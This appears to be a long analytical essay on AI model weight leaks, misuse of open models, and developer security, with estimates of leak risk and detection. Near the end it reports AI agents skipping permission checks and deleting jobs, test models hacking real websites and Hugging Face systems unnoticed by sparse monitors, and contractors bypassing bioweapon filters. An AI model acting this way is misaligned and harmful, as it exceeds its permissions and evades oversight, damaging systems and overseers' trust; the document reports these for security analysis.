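The Google researcher thought that Google and OpenAI were both losing to people who worked on free models. The researcher wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The researcher called Meta "the one clear winner" because so many people were improving its model without pay and it could use their improvements in its own products. The researcher argued that Google should respond by publishing the weights of some small models.

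The evidence that these models had caught up was thin. The claim that Vicuna matched Google's chatbot Bard relied on grades from GPT-4, a method the researcher admitted was suspect. People comparing Koala with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but ChatGPT may still have won more often than it lost. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, wrote that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions.

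The researcher also predicted in the memo that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Companies still sell closed-weight models, partly because the best free ones have usually been somewhat worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. The researcher was right that many people would build on Meta's models, but wrong to expect that this would leave Google and OpenAI with little to sell.

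### Anything V3 and other anime models

Hobbyists also built on NovelAI's leaked image model. The tutorial site Aituts describes it as the predecessor of Anything V3, a very popular free model that it says people use to create "every major anime model today." Aituts misdates the leak by a month, and "every" is surely an exaggeration.

A comparison of the weights gives better evidence. Using a homemade similarity program, hobbyists found that Anything V3 was 98.3% similar to NovelAI's model and 84.1% similar to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Anlatan had started from. These percentages are hard to interpret, though. The program scored Stable Diffusion 1.2 and 1.4 as 71.5% similar, although 1.4 is a direct continuation of 1.2. It also scored Waifu Diffusion, an anime model that hobbyists generally considered free of leaked weights, as 95.5% similar to NovelAI's. Either Waifu Diffusion did contain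 leaked weights or the program gives high scores to anime models in general.

Another clue is that JosephusCheung's *ACertainThing*, the page for a variant of Anything V3, strongly recommends setting the software to use the output of CLIP's second-to-last layer, as NovelAI's model requires. The similarity, the setting and the common belief among users aren't proof, but together they make it very probable that Anything V3 contains NovelAI's weights.

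JosephusCheung understood that someone had made Anything V3 "by merging several models in just the right way". If merging is simple averaging, and three people in turn each mix the previous model half and half with an unrelated one, the leaked model's share falls to:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

In practice it probably fell more slowly, since the other models in a mix often contained some of NovelAI's weights too.

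After a few rounds of merging, some makers lost track of what their models contained. On Hugging Face, a user asked one maker whether the model was based on the leaked NAI model or a merge containing it. The maker replied that the leaked model wasn't the base but could have come in through a merge, and "I forgot which models I merged it with." The maker promised to start the next version from Waifu Diffusion. Another hobbyist, who had started from a copy of Anything V3 with "most of the NAI removed", gave a list of ingredients with question marks for two entries.

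According to *modelDNA* (2026), earlier researchers found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parentage, and nobody checks the parentage that uploaders do state. The paper offers a way to identify the parents of merged models. A program takes a sample of weights from the merged model and its possible parents, then looks for the proportions that best reproduce the merge. This worked on merges whose recipes were public, but the candidates must include the actual parents.

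In 2024, NovelAI officially released its old model, which gave researchers a lawful copy to use for comparison. The release also made things more awkward for businesses, because its license bars commercial use. A company that builds a product on an old merged anime model may not be able to find out whether that restriction applies.

### What the leaks cost the developers

NovelAI survived the leak of its main product. Ossa, Doğan and colleagues at Anlatan built NovelAI's V3 image model on SDXL, which Stability AI had released for anyone to use (*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*, 2024). By 2026 the company could afford to train its own model from scratch. NovelAI says its V5 model took 268,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. The original Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours on the much slower A100.

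Some people who could run the leaked model at home must still have canceled a subscription or never bought one, but Anlatan has not published figures showing how many.

Meta lost no sales from the leak because it wasn't charging for LLaMA. It lost some control over who used the model but gained a great deal of unpaid development. *Position*, discussed below, reports that openness did not measurably reduce Meta's revenue from hosted models, but Meta had no hosted-model business when LLaMA leaked.

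### Did the leak cause the growth of open-weight models?

On July 18, 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for free commercial use by all but the very largest companies. Many other developers have since published their weights. Crediting the leak for this means assuming that people needed the leaked files to do what they did, that no equally good model was about to appear, and that Meta would otherwise have kept Llama 2 closed.

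Hobbyists needed the leaked files in March 2023, because a programmer with no affiliation had little chance of getting LLaMA officially. The Google researcher noted that individuals could experiment at once, while companies had to worry about the license. Stanford, however, made Alpaca with official access, and other academic groups could have done similar work without the leak, though more slowly if Meta was slow to process their applications.

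The assumption that nothing comparable was coming is much weaker. The free language models of early 2023 were inferior to LLaMA, and the largest from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI had 20 billion parameters to LLaMA's 65 billion. But on March 28, less than four weeks after the leak, the chip company Cerebras published models it had trained from scratch. The Google researcher concluded that people no longer depended on LLaMA. That conclusion was premature, because most of the later projects in the memo's timeline still used it.

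By early June, the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had published Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat that Falcon was even better than LLaMA, so "it wouldn't have made much difference" to progress whether Meta had released LLaMA. The institute must have been working on Falcon for months by then, although LLaMA's popularity may have affected its decision to publish.

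Falcon was openly released about three months after LLaMA leaked, which suggests that the leak gave hobbyists a capable model about three months early. That gave people time to write a lot of software for LLaMA and get used to it, which probably led more of them to choose Meta's later models over Falcon.

There is little evidence that the leak changed Meta's mind about its next model. Within a week, Meta said it would not end its open research (Fortune, 2023). In mid-June, VentureBeat relayed a report in The Information that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and noted that Meta's FAIR laboratory had favored openness since 2013. Seeing thousands of programmers work on the model for free may also have helped persuade Meta's managers to drop the noncommercial license, but Meta has not said so in any public document.

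A good test of the claim would compare people who could get official access to LLaMA with people who could not. If the leak mattered, the second group's work should have grown faster after early March 2023.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI companies should have to release small versions of their best models, calls the uptake of Meta's models a "natural experiment". It reports about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper and more than 60 safety studies that used LLaMA derivatives. These figures show how popular the models were but not what would have happened without them, and they cover both the leaked model and successors that Meta released openly.

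*Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) compares the excitement over LLaMA to the burst of activity after the image model Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Stable Diffusion had leaked too, but only a few days before its official release. People build quickly on a good model once they can download it, largely regardless of whether the developer meant them to have it.

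The leak therefore probably brought hobbyists' work forward by about three months and led most of them to use Meta's design. It may also have nudged Meta toward a commercial license. The broader growth of open-weight models had other causes and would almost certainly have happened anyway.

### Spam and fraud

Some people expected the LLaMA leak to do harm quickly. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts."

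AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay posted ten days after Meta's announcement, was skeptical. Free models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, and the essay reported no documented malicious use outside a research study. There were many known cases of people using AI to save effort or make money, such as students who cheated on homework and a news site that published faulty financial advice. The essay took these cases as a sign that malicious use would have come to light too.

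The essay also gave a reason for the lack of malicious cases. Scam messages are already cheap to write, and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for them. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, agreed in June that spammers had much cheaper options than a language model. The essay also cited a paper claiming that scammers deliberately write implausible emails to weed out skeptical readers, but its writers had to back away from that part of their argument when Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of field research, objected that no on-the-ground evidence really supported it.

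They also proposed that people reconsider how dangerous such models were if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were looking for such reports. In a June 6 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, they named two cases (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers. The first is a nuisance at worst, and the second involved researchers with official access. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting LLaMA, but gave no example of any who had done so.

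Early predictions that LLaMA would cause a flood of spam look wrong, at least for the months when it was the best free model. The evidence is weaker for later years. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to stop them from refusing requests, and some specifically for malicious tasks. Since July 2023, though, they have been able to start from Llama 2 or another free model instead.

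It is also practically impossible to tell from a scam email whether a leaked model wrote it. The leaked LLaMA files were identical to the ones Meta sent to approved researchers, so they produced the same text. A criminal could also have used a hosted model or written the email by hand. An increase in fraud after March 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that the leak contributed to it.

### Sexual imagery

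The harm done with image models is much better documented. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) is a study of 4chan users who make fake nude pictures of real people. Most of the explicit adapters they share depict female celebrities. Of all the adapters they shared, 35.9% were for SDXL and 29.5% were for Flux, another image model with public weights.

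Developers published both of those models on purpose. SDXL 0.9 did leak, but Stability AI replaced it with version 1.0 within weeks, and someone making an adapter years later would have had no reason to use the older version. Some of the remaining third of the adapters could be for models descended from NovelAI's, but an anime model is a poor choice for imitating a real celebrity.

The study also shows how hard it is to withdraw such a model. Almost all the explicit models reached 4chan's users through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or the image-model site Civitai, and 63% had since been deleted from those sites at least once. People could still download them through other links.

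Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stability AI briefly called a leak and then stopped contesting, was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face in 2025, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). A deepfake made with it would have been the same, and no different for the victim, whichever company had the right to publish the model. The sexual imagery is therefore strong evidence about the risks of publishing image models, but very weak evidence about the additional harm from leaks.

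### The senators' letter

Blumenthal and Hawley mainly objected to Meta's decision to hand out the files. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, given how little it had done to prevent this. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they thought that, for the time being, a company could control abuse better by keeping its model on its own servers.

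The senators asked Zuckerberg to answer by June 15. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop the model from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's servers instead. They also requested copies of any takedown notices and Meta's rules on when a model is too capable to publish. The answers would settle several open questions about the leak, but neither Meta nor the senators seem to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a staff meeting that week, he restated Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

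Some of the senators' evidence was unsound. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline of the article they cited says that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. They also contrasted LLaMA with ChatGPT, which refused to write a note from someone posing as a relative in need of money. This was a fair point about risk, but it compared a finished product with a model that Meta had offered to researchers as raw material.

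Several critics told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open research. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the think tank R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else." He feared that lawmakers would next press the websites that host open models, restricting open models without passing a law. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together, but added that he didn't want to encourage conspiracy theories. Prakash called the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology."

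Falcon and Prakash both ran companies that worked with open-source AI, so they had a commercial interest in the matter. Manning, who did not speak for such a company, made a more measured case. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, and wanted rules that applied to everyone who built or used large models. But he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than the free ones. He thought regulating how people used a technology was often better than regulating access to it.

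The two senators' public letter asked questions and did not propose a ban, but it still put pressure on Meta because they sat on a committee that was considering AI legislation. If the letter was meant to make Meta more cautious about releasing weights, it failed, since Meta released Llama 2 exactly six weeks later.

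## What the cases show about partners, insiders and protection

Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved for LLaMA, and the answer is still not public. The number matters because any of those researchers could have leaked the model. Most of the other cases have similar gaps:

| Model | Who held the files | Roughly how many people | What limited copying | Days from first outside access to leak | Source identified? |
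|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Approved researchers | 1,000 | License | 7 to 9 | No |
| NovelAI's image model | Anlatan's own staff | Unknown | Private repository and storage | Not applicable (no outside access before the break-in) | No |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | Unknown | License and emailed download links | At most 6 | Not publicly |
| SDXL 0.9 | Approved researchers | Unknown | Personal license | Unknown, at most 36 | No |
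| Miqu | Early-access customers | Unknown (Mistral had four customers in September 2023) | Unknown, probably a contract | Unknown, at most about 123 | Only as a customer's employee |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and perhaps its launch partners | Unknown | Probably a privacy setting on a web page | Unknown | No |

Stable Diffusion is the only case with a published count of the people who had access to the weights, and that count is a round number from a trade publication. Mistral may not have known how many people had access to Miqu.

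Stable Diffusion and LLaMA both leaked within nine days, while Miqu may have stayed private for four months. Fewer people probably had Miqu, but there was also less demand for it, because hardly anyone outside Mistral and its customers knew it existed. Stability AI and Meta had announced their models publicly, so strangers were already asking for copies.

The table can't show how often sharing a model leads to a leak, because it leaves out every research program and customer deployment in which the files stayed private.

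### How risk grows with the number of holders

As with Stability AI's thousand researchers, the chance of at least one leak among *n* independent holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each holder's chance of leaking the files. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that each holder leaks | 40 holders | 1,000 holders | 4,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 10% | 33% |
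| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | over 99% | over 99% |

To estimate the risk of a leak, a developer first has to decide whether to count companies or people as holders of the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. If it had sent the weights to the companies instead, and 100 people at each could copy them, there would have been 4,000 holders. If each holder independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the estimated risk of a leak would be 98% with those 4,000 people as the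 holders, compared with 4% if only the 40 companies were counted.

Nobody knows the right value of *p*, the chance that any one researcher leaks the model. One leak among Stability AI's thousand researchers is compatible with very different values. If each researcher had a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak would have been about 5%, and if each had a 1 in 100 chance, a leak would have been almost certain. The simple estimate of 1 in 1,000 is also biased upward, because it comes from a case that people remember because it leaked.

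The probability of a leak also rises with time. A holder who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model each week has about a 5% chance over a year. With forty such holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 88%. That is a good reason to end a partner's access when the project ends, although the developer can't be sure that the partner deleted every copy.

### When holders are not independent

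In practice, holders affect one another's risk of leaking the model. Researchers at one university may share a server, where one weak password would expose all their copies. Colleagues may also adopt the same attitude toward the license. If their behavior were perfectly linked, either all of them would leak the model or none would, and the chance of a leak would be just *p*, the chance for a single holder (for example, 0.1%).

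At the other extreme, no two holders would ever both leak the model, and the chance of a leak would be *n* × *p*, up to a maximum of 100%. That is 4% for 40 holders, almost the same as with independence, and 100% for a thousand. The independence assumption can therefore greatly overstate the risk, but for a small group it can understate it only slightly.

Holders also differ in how trustworthy they are. Suppose 999 of a thousand researchers would never share the file and one certainly would. The average probability that a researcher leaks it is still one in a thousand, but a leak is certain. Randomly halving the group would lower the risk to 50%, while finding and rejecting that one applicant would remove it.

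Vetting helps most when the risk comes from a few people whom the developer can recognize in advance. The academic email address that Stability AI required for SDXL 0.9 shows where someone works or studies, but very little about whether they will share a file.

### Requiring two people

A developer can also prevent any employee from copying the weights alone. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* calls this "two-party control" and compares it to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, included on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), would require employees who need the weights to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Their access would then be temporary and as narrow as possible.

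Suppose that 100 employees can request access and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to leak the model. Without a second approval, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is willing. If a leak takes two willing employees, the chance is:

1 − 0.999^100 − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99 ≈ 0.5%

This cuts the risk by a factor of about 20, and more if two willing employees would struggle to find each other. But that estimate holds only if honest colleagues refuse bad requests. A colleague who approves every request from a trusted teammate adds almost no protection. A leaker with a normal reason to use the weights may not need to lie until the last step.

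Two-party control also covers only the systems where the developer enforces it. Even if Mistral had required two people to approve every copy made in its own offices, a customer's employee could still have uploaded Miqu without anyone else's approval.

### Seven hours for a terabyte

Someone who can reach the weights still has to move them. On the llama-dl page, shawwn reported downloading all four LLaMA models to a server in Chicago in 98 minutes:

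235,164,838,073 bytes ÷ 5,892 seconds ≈ 40 megabytes (MB) per second

At 40 MB per second, a one-terabyte model takes about seven hours to transfer. An employee could start the transfer in the evening and finish before colleagues came in the next morning. The LLaMA torrent was running at about 11 MB per second at the time, so a terabyte would have taken about 25 hours.

Developers can slow such a transfer. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. To make stealing a terabyte take 30 days, a developer would have to cap the total outgoing traffic available to a thief at about 0.39 MB per second, roughly a hundredth of the speed of llama-dl. A thief who first quantized the model from 16 bits to 4 would need only about a week.

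A limit that low is practical for some systems because text takes up little space. If a token is about four characters long, a chatbot that writes 10 tokens a second sends about 40 bytes a second. Ignoring the extra data that networks add, 0.39 MB per second is enough for nearly 10,000 answers at once. A service writing a million answers at once would need 40 MB per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in about seven hours.

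A large developer therefore can't rely on one limit for all traffic. It could send answers to users through a channel that accepts only text in the expected form, and set a much lower limit for all other traffic from the machines that hold the weights. Slowing a theft from seven hours to a month also achieves little unless someone checks the traffic logs during that month.

Such limits protect small models much less. At 0.39 MB per second, copying the 22 GB of NovelAI checkpoints that LibreSD later posted would take about 16 hours. Once Stability AI, Meta and Mistral had given their models to recipients, a limit on the developer's own network would have made no difference.

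### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Partners who have only hosted access to a model have no weights to leak, but they can still let unauthorized people use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

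The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that they guessed the model's location from how Anthropic had named or placed earlier models, which they knew from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The source told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but only its members could know whether that is true.

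Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating, and that it had no indication of any effect on its own systems or of activity outside the contractor's environment. It gave more detail in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes. A few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a hosted model, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

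These findings probably concern the group that Bloomberg described. Both accounts involve contractors, the same model and the same month, and two weeks before Bloomberg's article would be early April, around the time of the announcement. However, The Next Web does not connect the two, and guessing a location is somewhat different from exploiting a flaw to get a key. The accounts may describe different steps of one intrusion.

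After an outsider alerted Anthropic, it contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says the contractors took no weights or customer data. No outside investigator seems to have confirmed this, but it is plausible, because an API key normally lets its holder send prompts to a model without giving access to the underlying files.

Once Presser had publicized the leaked LLaMA link, Meta closed it almost as fast as Anthropic closed the contractors' route to Mythos Preview. The outcomes differed because other people already had the LLaMA weights by then, while the contractors had no copy of Mythos Preview to fall back on.

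Revoking access does not undo what people did with the model while they had it. For about two weeks, outsiders could have collected working cyberattack code or answers for distillation, which they would still have. Anthropic also depended on a tip to discover the access, and a group that kept quiet might have continued using Mythos Preview for much longer.

### The power to switch off a model

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Anthropic complied by revoking all its customers' access to both models, although it did not think the government's concern justified the measure.

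Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access to the preview version. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. A developer that had given all its users the model's weights could not have cut off only some of them.

Mistral's customers might see the June order as a reason to hold their own copy of the weights, since a company with one could have kept using the model. Mistral's founders had warned that hosted services could put a customer's data under another country's laws, and the order meant that customers could also lose access to the model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected to the order, partly because it took a useful tool away from defenders.

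Hosting also lets a developer offer the same weights with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic put broader filters around Fable and released it widely, but let only invited organizations use Mythos. Someone who stole either model's weights would have both models without the filters.

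### Do AI developers protect weights poorly?

The six leaks can be read as evidence that AI developers protect their weights poorly. They happened within two years, and two of them involved Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. Apart from the NovelAI break-in, they apparently took no hacking. People passed on files they were allowed to have, or published them too soon. A company that can't prevent this would seem to have little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service.

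But most of these developers were not trying hard to keep their models secret, and had little reason to. Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Llama 3.1 405B were all due for release, and Miqu was already out of date. LLaMA had been cheap by Meta's standards, and the company had already decided to send the weights to outsiders. These leaks are poor evidence of how well the same companies guard models they intend to keep private.

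NovelAI is the exception, because its developer, Anlatan, was selling access to the model and had a strong commercial reason to protect the weights. But Anlatan was a startup little more than a year old, so the breach is fair evidence about security at small, fast-growing AI companies and much weaker evidence about Google or OpenAI.

The excuse is also less convincing for LLaMA and Miqu than for the models that were due for release, because Meta and Mistral had something to lose. Meta had said it wanted to prevent misuse, and Miqu was about as good as the best model Mistral sold. Both companies accepted the risk of a leak, Meta in return for outside research and Mistral in return for customers' business.

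Even if the developers weren't trying to protect their weights, they might still have failed if they had tried. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The August 2026 risk report also excludes state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

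That admission concerns a different sort of person from the one who leaked Miqu. A second approval or a limit on outgoing traffic might stop an over-enthusiastic employee who wants to share a good model. The leaks therefore support the narrower criticism that developers often let people copy weights without even these basic obstacles.

### Lessons for sharing weights

Once weights leave the developer's systems, they are only as secure as the least careful person who can copy them, however much the model is worth. A developer should send weights to a partner only if it could tolerate seeing them published. Stability AI could tolerate that, and Mistral turned out to be able to as well, but a company that considers its model too dangerous to release could not.

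Researchers are the hardest group to serve under this rule, because many of them need to look inside a model. In 2024, Anthropic intended to give its own researchers tools that worked well "without direct access to model weights". As a compromise, a developer could offer outsiders similar tools to inspect a model's internal values or run further training on the developer's machines. The developer would have to pay for the computing, and researchers who wanted to criticize the company might not like it watching their work.

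When a business customer must have the files, the contract should name the people who can access them and require two approvals for each copy. A different watermark for each customer can help trace a leak only after it happens. Download links should expire quickly and stop working after the expected number of downloads. These limits would not have prevented the LLaMA torrent, since the leaker already had the files, but they would have stopped Meta's servers from sending them to Presser days later.

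Companies that store or run a model for its developer are partners too. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. The basic point is sound but slightly overstated, because encryption that keeps the host from reading the weights can reduce the need for trust. Anthropic now expects its exposure to grow as it rents more computers from suppliers with uneven security. Its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, responded to the post.

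Contractors can also make the number of insiders far larger than the number of employees. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to a model and rate its answers. Outside companies vetted these people, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of those companies before April 2026. If all 50,000 had held the weights, even a one-in-a-million chance of each person leaking them would have meant about a 5% risk of a leak. They had only hosted access, which is the main reason this was a misuse problem and not a weight leak.

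Developers also need to count software that acts with an employee's permissions as an insider. The commentary on the risk report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged and who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents. Staff noticed the incident because jobs disappeared, which would not have happened if an agent had only copied a file.

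## What the public record can and cannot show about frontier model security

A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The public heard about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because someone posted the files for others to use. If a thief keeps the files private, outsiders have nothing to download and compare.

As of December 2026, no developer, government or court has publicly confirmed that anyone stole or leaked the weights of a frontier closed-weight model. There is no confirmed case at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI in any year from 2022 on. The closest public incidents all fall short in some way:

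| Period | Developer | What got out | Weights of a frontier closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Confidential files on AI chips and data centers | No |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Details from employees' internal discussions | No, according to the press |
| 2024 | Mistral | Miqu, an old model | No, since GPT-4 was better |
| 2025 | xAI | Confidential information, according to the company's lawsuits | No public sign of it |
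| 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview | No, according to Anthropic |

A looser definition would change the answer. LLaMA 65B was close to the frontier, but Meta was already sending its weights to researchers. NovelAI's and Mistral's leaked models were closed to the public, but neither was at the frontier.

### How a theft becomes public

The public learns of a secret theft only if someone detects it, someone discloses it, and other people believe them. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 80%, the chance that the public finds out is:

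0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

The numbers are invented, but they show how most thefts could stay hidden even if no single obstacle is very large.

llamanon and miqudev wanted an audience and announced their leaks themselves, so it didn't matter whether Meta or Mistral would have noticed. If a government boasted about a theft, the developer would look for the way in and close it. A rival company would also be inviting a lawsuit.

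### How long a theft can go unnoticed

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, started uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, according to US prosecutors. He copied their contents into the notes program on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after he began. It found the earlier uploads after he resigned and it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

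In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights.

The case shows that an employee can take valuable AI secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies for a long time before anyone notices. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because thousands of pages of text take up far less space than a frontier model. A limit on outgoing traffic that would catch a terabyte could easily miss Ding's PDFs. Ding also drew attention to himself by pitching a startup at a conference, which an intelligence service would presumably have told its agent not to do.

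Anthropic has also been slow to notice some of its own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days later and found similar incidents, the earliest from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the April incident went undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught it.

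In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly. By thezvi's account, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The records existed, but nobody had searched them for this.

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic checks only a small sample of some internal traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents happened in a category where an automated monitor looked at 0.2% of the traffic. If the monitor picks calls to the model at random, its chance of seeing at least one call from a run of 100 is:

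1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

It also has to recognize that something is wrong with the call.

A failure can also disable the logs that would reveal it. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that the same setting turned off the log of suspicious requests, so finding them later required going back to the raw conversations. After discovering the problem, Anthropic wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

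These incidents are a good reason not to assume that a well-funded developer would notice a theft of model weights within days. They do not directly measure how quickly Anthropic would notice one. The company has separate protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and automatic searches for unusual activity.

### Why a developer might say nothing

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

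OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not see a threat to national security.

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 15 months before the public did. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, saying he had leaked other information, and it disputed his description of its security.

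OpenAI might treat a theft of weights differently. More people would have to work on the response, which would make the theft harder to keep secret, and executives would find it harder to argue that the loss didn't matter to outsiders. But the company would also have much more to lose by admitting the theft. The case shows that a major developer has kept a known breach quiet, but nobody can tell how many similar breaches reporters never learned about.

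Developers also differ in how much they publish. Anthropic appears often in accounts of AI security failures partly because it reports many of its own. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. A reader who judged security by counting public incidents would penalize Anthropic for being open.

### Why people might not believe it

If someone says that a closed model's weights have been stolen, outsiders have no official copy to compare with the alleged one, and an imitation could give similar answers. Mistral settled the question for Miqu, but a less forthcoming company could have left it unresolved.

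A thief can give the public evidence of the theft by publishing the weights, since a file that works as well as the best hosted model would be hard to dismiss as a fake. But a spy has no reason to publish them, because that gives the model to everybody, including the spy's competitors.

### What a clean record says about the rate of theft

A record with no known thefts does put a limit on how common they can be. Suppose that each developer loses weights to theft at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that each theft has a chance *d* of becoming public. If *N* is the number of developers multiplied by the number of years, the expected number of publicly known thefts is *r* × *N* × *d*. The chance that there are none is:

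e^(−*r* × *N* × *d*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ (*N* × *d*) ≈ 3 ÷ (*N* × *d*)

At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, which gives these bounds:

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Upper bound per developer per year | Equivalent number of thefts in 20 developer-years |
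|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 15 |
| 5% | 3 | 60 |

These are limits and not estimates. The true number of thefts could be zero in every row.

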